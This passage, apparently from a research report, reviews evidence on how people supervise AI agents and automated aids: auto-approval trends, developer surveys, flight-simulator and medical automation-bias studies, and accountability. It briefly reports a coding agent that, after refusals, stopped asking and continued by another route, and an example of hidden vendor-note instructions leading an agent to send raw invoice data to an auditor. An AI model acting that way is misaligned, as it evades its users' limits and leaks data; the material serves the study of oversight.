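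The second experiment varied 88 students' experience with the aid. Half saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start, and half did not. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before it failed at the end of the session.

| | No earlier failure | Failure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Essential readings opened (20-diagnosis groups) | 92.0% | 97.4% |
| Accepted the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
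| Accepted the final wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Accepted the final wrong diagnosis, both groups | 20.4% | 4.5% |

Manzey and colleagues also asked the 20-diagnosis groups how much they trusted the aid. Among students who had seen no failure, trust rose over about the first 15 diagnoses, then dropped below its starting level when the aid failed. An early failure caused a sharp drop that was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and it never caught up with the other group's. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

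The students who had seen an early failure kept checking by opening nearly all the essential readings, even after their trust had recovered.

A longer run of success did not make students significantly more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. This counts against the idea that each good result makes people a little more careless. However, only 11 students made the error, too few to rule out a modest effect. The researchers had also trained everyone to check, and the longest sessions lasted about two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work, such effects develop over months and years.

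People may also learn only a narrow lesson from a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and only warned the others that failures could happen. Those who had experienced the misses monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully and made just as many commission errors. Similarly, an accounts manager who discovers that her agent missed a duplicate invoice might start looking for duplicates but keep accepting its currency conversions.

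### What usage records show

The largest body of evidence on how people supervise agents at work comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

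Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. Anthropic measured this by turn, the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, and it can be a sensible use of time. It suits software well because developers can test code and compare versions before release. An accounts manager who watches payments go out has fewer chances to reverse them.

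The increase in interruptions suggests that experienced users haven't simply stopped watching, but it doesn't show that they watch more closely. If their turns were twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute of work than interrupting 5% did before. The averages also don't show whether the people who auto-approved were the ones who interrupted. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

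Many interruptions weren't about catching mistakes. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 of them by reason. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), then because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In another 7% of cases, people had received enough help to continue by themselves. An interruption rate doesn't show what share of the agent's mistakes people stopped, which one would need to know to tell watchful supervision from habit.

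Default settings could explain part of the growth in auto-approval. Everyone started with a permission request for each action, so some users may have wanted more autonomy from the first day but taken a few weeks to find the setting. That default ended in August 2026 for new sessions on most individual and team plans, so many newer users may never go through a stage of approving every step.

Some evidence links greater freedom for agents to better results. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models and the product also improved during this period, and Anthropic's employees are better placed than most users to know what its agent can do.

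### Who stays long enough to be counted

The figures for experienced users describe only people who kept using the tool. Suppose 100 people start, and 20 auto-approve every session while 80 never do. If all 20 auto-approvers but only 30 of the others reach 750 sessions, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

This could well have happened in Anthropic's analysis, which covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Their patience for permission requests probably differs from that of someone who opens the agent twice a week. People who lost files to the agent may also have stopped using it, leaving fewer users with the kind of experience that made the Berlin students more careful.

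Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, gives another reason to expect some users to quit at higher rates than others. It used a model to rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. When a session ran into trouble, novices failed and left without a line of code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. People who often give up on a session may be more likely to give up on the tool, though the analysis did not track whether they did.

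Agents also worked for longer stretches without supervision when users knew the task better. A typical prompt from a novice led to about 5 agent actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. The gap shrank considerably but remained when Anthropic compared similar work by people in similar occupations. So part of what looks like growing trust in the agent may be growing skill at instructing it. Following the same people from their first session to their last would help separate learning from selection, but it would not show what those who left would have done had they stayed.

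### Reading a 97% approval rate

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. The company suggested that many people were clicking by reflex. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the figure to explain why an automated check would replace most of these requests by default, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

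The figure alone can't show overreliance, because nobody knows how many requests deserved refusal. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the harmful ones. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, and a 97% rate would mean that people refuse too often. Anthropic concedes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

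The rate also excludes any action that users have allowed the agent to take without asking. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, a much higher rate than for single commands. This suggests that they were willing to say no when they had something worth reading. But plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, and sending one back is an easy way to improve it.

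Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding study and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

This is better evidence of careless approval than the 97%, because the testers should have refused every one of these requests. But they were working in an environment set up for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. Under the cost model, people with so little at stake would not check. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and may do better. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

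### How developers answer permission requests

In two studies from late 2026, developers reported what they do when an agent requests permission. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Response to permission requests | Share |
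|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file they name | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

People scrutinized some requests more than others. About 77% looked more closely if the agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so if the request was unexpected. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other permissions. Most would never give an agent sensitive data (62%) or full administrator rights (56%). This selectiveness saves effort where mistakes would do little harm, and much of it would count as appropriate reliance under strategy grading.

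Some people in the interviews had stopped sorting. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours left to deliver some code, would not read anything and planned to test the code afterwards. A third complained that clicking every 10 seconds defeated the point of using an agent. Writing rules in advance does not necessarily spare people repeated requests. Salerno and colleagues note that in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who could set standing rules mostly chose to have the agent ask.

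People also supervised their agents in ways other than approving requests. In the survey, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent as it worked, 52% checked the result at the end, 51% set limits before it started, and 40% let it run with little active monitoring. About 32% paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times, while 70% paid more attention to important or risky work. These answers support Anthropic's view that many experienced users supervise differently, but they also show that a sizeable group sometimes hardly supervises.

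Survey respondents may overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, yet fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. A third admitted to becoming less careful, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views on the subject.

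Workers can't always be sure that an agent will respect a refusal. One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits that the refusals were meant to set.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. They asked separately about reviewing the code an agent produces and approving the actions it takes while working. An action such as reading a password file or calling an outside service may not show up in the finished code, so a developer can review every line and still miss it.

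Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant. For individual types of action, the share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. But developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, gave closer review to several of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands.

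People who gave agents more autonomy did not make up for it by examining requests more closely. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 development activities with approval habits for seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, and they did so significantly less often in none of them. Autonomy varied much more between developers (27.6% of the variation) than between activities (2.1%), although most of the variation remained unexplained.

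Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These developers may know more about which actions are harmless, or they may supervise agents in some other way, but the survey data don't show which.

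Supervision was demanding even for people who felt that agents saved them work. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the 10 supervision activities in the survey very or extremely demanding. Half sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. When Wu and colleagues asked respondents what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, 66% of the answers mentioned reliability, but 59% mentioned something else: limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of its actions, or a way to undo them.

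Wu and colleagues state four further ideas as hypotheses, which their survey did not test:

- Developers will review requests more closely and decide better if they can preview an action's effects.
- Those who watch the agent and interrupt it will review its requests less closely.
- Reviews will become less close as requests accumulate during a session.
- Demanding supervision leads people to approve code they don't fully understand, and not the other way round.

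The second hypothesis is close to Anthropic's favourable account of experienced users, and the third is the fatigue account. Both could be true of the same person. The testers' results fit the third, but their habits may not carry over to developers' own projects.

The survey has other limits. It recorded people's impressions at one point in time, so it can't show what causes what. It also left out anyone who had given up on agents. Wu and colleagues also warn against treating approval without close review as a mistake, since it can be reasonable when the action is familiar or low-risk.

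### Why repeated approval is poor evidence of trust

People approve requests for reasons other than trust, such as fatigue. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files and judged that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. The researchers conclude that such users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. Public reports mostly concern failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often unsupervised work ends well.

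In 31 of the reports, the permission request showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. A user who approves it may trust the agent, or may not know what she has agreed to.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such information matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

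Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs.

| What the request displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
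| The same information, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per design, Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that it made no difference. Unsafe requests were far more common than they would be in most offices, which probably made the volunteers more suspicious than usual. Even so, people given only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They presumably gave many of those approvals without knowing what the agent was about to do, because volunteers who could see this refused more often.

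Better information takes time to read, and the manager with 300 payments due by five o'clock may not have that time. She would need two and three-quarter hours at 33 seconds per payment, compared with an hour and 20 minutes at 16 seconds.

The reason for an approval matters when software learns from past decisions what to stop asking about. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeatedly clicking "allow" is not enough to show that a person wants the software to give the same answer for her in future. If the manager approved a supplier's last 50 bills at ten to five because she was rushing to meet a deadline, the invoice agent would be wrong to infer that she wants it to stop asking about that supplier.

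## Why people miss the errors of automated systems

Someone who approves an AI agent's mistake may never have looked at the evidence against it, may have looked but missed the problem, or may have noticed the problem and assumed that the agent knew better. Psychologists began to test these possibilities in the 1990s with simulated flights. Medical researchers have since studied doctors who receive wrong advice from AI, and doctors who receive good advice but gain little from it.

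### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. Each student completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the right button. The flights contained 100 such events.

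Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the map or gauges on the same screen contradicted them. Of the 39 aided students in the analysis, nine followed all six and one followed none.

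Students with the aid nevertheless did better overall. The middle row of this table is the difference between the other two.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided students when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. The loss may be overstated, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even a wrong one. This may be partly why unaided students did so much better on these 12 events than on the other 88. In the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) emphasised that unaided participants outperformed aided ones, which is true of the events on which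 the aid failed but not of the total.

A student who always obeyed the aid and never looked at the gauges would have scored 88. The aided students scored almost exactly the same, so on balance their own monitoring added very little to what the aid could do alone.

After the flights, Skitka asked the aided students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. Students who agreed more strongly made more errors. The correlations were apparently 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors (the table in NASA's scanned copy is missing a row, but the text confirms both links).

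These correlations don't show which came first. Students may have become careless because they felt the aid had taken over the job, or they may have followed it out of habit and afterwards described this as handing over responsibility. Errors were also more common among students who believed the aid made them more accurate (0.44 and 0.59). With only 39 people, the questionnaire can't separate the effect of a sense of shared responsibility from that of believing in the aid's accuracy.

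### A second crew member, a warning and a lesson

Skitka's second experiment, published in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a colleague or better instructions would help. This time every crew had the aid. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the controls while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

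Skitka told one group of crews that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and told two other groups that they must. One of those two groups first learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

Neither a second crew member nor the "Verify" prompt made a detectable difference to either kind of error. The instructions made no detectable difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. They did affect commission errors:

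| What crews learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, and what errors people tend to make | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better than the others. The order to check may have helped slightly, since an experiment with about 32 crews per group could easily miss an improvement of half an error. Even the crews who had learned about the errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

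The lesson may have reduced only commission errors because a wrong instruction can prompt people to remember what they learned. An unannounced event gives them no such prompt, so they would have to keep watching throughout the flight. If the same is true in an office, training an accounts manager about automation bias might help her question a payment the agent recommends, but do less to help her find a duplicate invoice it overlooked.

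### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these errors. Four of them make different predictions about when people will go wrong.

| Explanation | Errors should be more common when |
|---|---|
| **Saved effort:** checking is work, and the system offers a way to avoid it | The evidence is slow or difficult to check |
| **Attention drawn elsewhere:** other tasks compete with monitoring | People do several things at once, even if they are experts |
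| **Belief that the system is better:** people trust its judgement over other evidence | People think highly of the system, even if they have seen evidence that it is wrong |
| **Diffusion of responsibility:** people do less when they share a job | Another person or a machine is also watching |

Skitka ran three more studies to find out whether people fail to look at contrary evidence or look at it and dismiss it. In these, 200 students read about a conflict between a computer and ordinary gauges in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant. In the aircraft version, the computer reported a fire in the first engine, but the gauges indicated that the second engine was failing. The students decided several times which source to believe, as Skitka varied how reliable each one was.

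The students' average choices were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). So students did not favour the computer when shown the evidence from both sources. In the aircraft version, they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight experiments had failed to look at the gauges, not that they had looked and decided to trust the aid.

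This supports the idea that people are saving effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also supports it, reporting that clinicians are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. However, students with the aid in the first flight experiment said they had tried just as hard as the students without it.

Reading a scenario is also very different from monitoring a busy screen. People monitoring a screen can look at the evidence without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students apparently did. A company that records which documents its staff open before approving a payment would count such people as careful.

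The car and power plant studies also suggested another reason for commission errors. When one source called for an action, such as stopping the car, and the other implied doing nothing, students tended to follow the one that called for action. The aid in the flight experiments generally called for action too, so some people who followed its wrong instructions may have done so because they preferred to act, not because they deferred to machines.

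Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a theory based on attention. Their review found that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when they also have manual tasks to do, and that simple practice does not fix this. The theory fits the flight task, in which the joystick needed constant attention, and it would also fit a manager who reviews payments while answering email.

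But the aided students did not become significantly better at tracking the target, as they should have if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. Automation bias also doesn't seem to require competing tasks. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites studies that found it among people with only one task.

An exaggerated belief in the machine has the weakest support as a general explanation. The students in the first experiment underestimated the aid. They thought that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Opinions of the aid did matter to some extent, because students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. (Skitka's text interprets this result the other way round, as if those who thought the aid most reliable had made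 the fewest errors, but the questions asked how often it failed.)

People may also defer to advice regardless of who gives it. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate under either label. If people thought machines were especially trustworthy, wrong advice should have done more harm when it was labelled as AI advice.

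Diffusion of responsibility is well established among people who work together. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. The pairs in the second flight experiment fit this pattern. If each member had watched as carefully as someone flying alone and missed events independently of the other, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six unannounced events, compared with the average of 1.85. But the co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, so the result could equally reflect divided attention. A more direct test is to make individuals answer for their results and see whether they check more.

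### When doctors receive wrong advice

Students flying a simulator for course credit may not behave like professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

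Assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who had access to unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. They also chose the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the wrong advice lowered doctors' scores by about 28 points on each of those cases.

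The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors who received the flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did make this comparison. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

Experience gives some protection against missing these errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which made the product look credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

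| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. Very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. Correct suggestions probably improved the figures in the first column, so wrong advice probably accounts for only part of the drop. The radiologists were also responding to an invented product, in an experiment where a mistake could not hurt a patient.

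A newer trial suggests that doctors can reject more bad advice if they are shown which cases to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

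Physicians in the other group had the same medical knowledge and the same recommendations, so they could have avoided at least some of their errors. They may not have looked closely enough, or may not have known which recommendations to check more closely. But other AI models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves.

Doctors don't always copy what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a chatbot assisted before consultations with specialists. The researchers could do little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had this help from the notes of those who didn't. They regard this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. But the result doesn't show how well doctors would catch the chatbot's mistakes,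 because doctors who ignored it entirely would also have written notes like those of doctors without it.

### Why doctors with AI may do no better than doctors without it

Several studies have found that giving doctors a more accurate AI system improves their average accuracy little or not at all. This suggests that following AI too readily is not their only problem, because if it were, the more accurate system would have made them more accurate on average.

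In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour to work on up to six cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, not significantly different from the 74% for those who used only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access would have done much better if they had relied on it more.

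The most detailed evidence comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients and estimate the probability that each patient had various conditions. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Because most of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

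The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Their answers moved towards its predictions, so they hadn't ignored it. Their accuracy improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also made radiologists who were unsure of their own answer more accurate, and those who were confident less accurate. Clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they could use new information.

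Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. The first is *automation neglect*, or giving the AI's evidence too little weight. The second is treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading, when both come largely from the same image.

An example shows how the two mistakes work together. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia before anyone reads the X-ray. A radiologist's own reading raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, and the AI's reading alone would do the same. If the two readings used separate evidence, she should multiply the odds and arrive at 16 to 1, or 94%. If both were based on the same shadow, the AI's reading adds nothing and she should stay at 80%. A radiologist who treats the readings as separate but gives the AI only half its proper weight counts its evidence as 2 to 1 (the square root of 4). She arrives at 8 to 1,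 or 89%, which is too low if the evidence was separate and too high if it was the same.

Agarwal and colleagues show that people who only underweight AI advice still gain from it, just less than they should, so underweighting alone would not explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse. The advice can do harm only if people also misjudge how far it overlaps with what they already know. An accounts manager could make the same mistake if she and the agent both relied on a purchase order with the wrong price. The agent's approval would feel like a second opinion even though it was based on the same wrong price.

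These radiologists gave AI too little weight, while those in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong suggestions most of the time. The findings are compatible because Dratsch and colleagues presented a single rating, which people can adopt as their own, whereas Agarwal and colleagues presented probabilities. A person can also follow advice too rarely overall and still follow it in the wrong cases, as the invented manager did when she judged 100 invoices with an agent's help.

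Other analyses broadly support the finding of automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found it in a new experiment that used simple recommendations instead of probabilities. It also suggests that people give AI more weight when they think it is more accurate, so their beliefs about a system influence how much they rely on it, even if those beliefs can't explain every error.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) uses the data on the 227 radiologists to examine who benefits from AI. Martin converted the radiologists' probabilities into yes-or-no diagnoses, which were correct 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy also gained more. This result is less certain, because it was not statistically significant when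 Martin used two other measures of how well confidence matched accuracy.

Evidence from real hospitals is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied radiologists who used AI to help detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Their disagreements with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. They may have learned when the AI was right or stopped questioning it.

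When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The AI may have been right the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot, so the scans did not settle which was right. Recording where radiologists look might help, but *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, 2025) described the effect of AI on how they examine images as still unclear.

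### Is deferring a bias?

Students in the first flight experiment could have scored 88 by always obeying the aid, while students without it scored 83.68. Always obeying would have been the better choice if those had been the only two options.

But the students could also have glanced at the gauges, which were always right, so following most of the wrong instructions looks like a mistake. Saving the effort may still have been reasonable, because they received course credit for taking part and apparently faced no penalty for mistakes. In the cost model, a person with so little to lose would not check.

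Omission errors can also result from sensible reasoning, because when a good system raises no alarm, that is evidence that nothing is wrong. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) give the example of a radar operator who misses a target because the computer did not highlight it, and they question whether complacency is the main cause of such errors.

Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 invoices are duplicates, and its agent flags 94 of them with no false alarms. The other six are among 9,906 unflagged invoices, which would take the manager more than 80 hours to check at 30 seconds each. She should check them if each double payment would cost the company €50,000, but not if it would cost €50. In the €50 case, a researcher counting her omission errors would still find that she missed all six duplicates.

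Experiments that plant errors can make reasonable reliance look like a bias. Doctors who know that a language model usually gives good advice have some reason to follow it, and they can't know that a researcher has altered half of its recommendations. Some of the doctors in the Pakistani trial who followed wrong advice may have relied on it appropriately by Fok and Weld's strategy standard. However, the planted errors were clinically significant, and the doctors had the training to recognise at least some of them.

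In some settings, relying more on AI appears to do no harm. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) describes two trials in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. One trial used a single reading with AI support, and the other replaced the second radiologist with AI. Both approaches matched the results of the usual method while reducing human reading by 44% and 46%.

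Agarwal and colleagues' results are better evidence of a real error in reasoning, because they do not depend on planted mistakes. A radiologist who knew how accurate the AI was and how much its evidence overlapped with her own would never do worse on average after seeing its prediction, because she could always ignore it. But the radiologists in the study did worse on some types of case when they saw the prediction. The researchers conclude that, unless people learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own evidence better, hospitals should usually assign a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol have similarly proposed clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists, according to the radiology society RSNA (2025).

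A reviewer can also have good reason to defer and still defeat the purpose of the review. A company that asks a manager to review its AI agent's payments wants her to find the few that are wrong. If she approves them all because the agent is nearly always right, she will seldom be wrong, but the company will be no safer than if the agent had paid the bills without review.

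## Whether being held accountable makes people check more

A company that wants its staff to check an AI agent's work more closely might tell them they will have to explain their approvals. Psychologists have studied the effect of such expectations since at least the 1970s, mostly in tasks without machines, and found that accountability can improve people's judgement, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The few experiments with automated aids have also had mixed results.

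### When expecting to explain a decision improves it

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to find when accountability weakens a bias, has no effect on it or amplifies it. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis on people working with automation, summarizes their finding that the benefits were usually greatest when people knew before deciding that they would have to justify themselves and did not know their audience's views.

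An accounts manager who learns in the morning that an auditor will ask about the day's payments can still look for problems, but if she learns in the evening, she can only defend what she has approved. It also matters whether she knows the views of the person she answers to. If she knows that the finance director mainly wants suppliers paid on time, she can please him by approving everything, whereas if she doesn't know what he wants, she has to be ready to explain both the bad bills she let through and the good ones she held up. But as Wilkins points out, people at work usually know whom they answer to.

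*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter by Tetlock and Mellers about intelligence analysts, lists experiments in which accountability had good and bad effects. In some, accountable people judged probabilities more accurately and took evidence against their own hypotheses more seriously. In others, they became defensive, stuck with failing projects because they had already invested in them, or gave weight to barely relevant details. Accountability also made some people more averse to risk.

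Accountable people can also make different errors without making fewer. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling countries that are building nuclear weapons from those that are not. The analyst who most fears missing a weapons programme raises the most false alarms. Suppose the accounts manager stops 10 payments out of 1,000, of which 6 are wrong. The director starts asking her about every wrong payment that gets through, and she now stops 60, of which 9 are wrong. She catches three more wrong payments but also holds up 47 more correct ones, so she may have become no better at telling them apart.

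### Answering for the method or for the result

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). For example, an auditor holds a manager accountable for process by asking which documents she opened, and a director holds her accountable for outcomes by counting her wrong payments.

In the cost model, a manager with an exposure of 0.2 sends the cash forecast unchecked, because this costs her €10 on average and checking costs her €22. To make her check through outcome accountability alone, the company would have to raise her exposure above 0.5, so that a €1,000 error costs her more than €500. Alternatively, it could ask her to show her checks on one forecast in ten, and take €150 from her bonus if she has made none. Skipping the check would then cost her €25 on average, so she would check. Unlike a very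 harsh penalty for errors, this rule gives her no reason to prepare the forecast herself instead of delegating it. But it works only if the company can tell a real check from one done for show.

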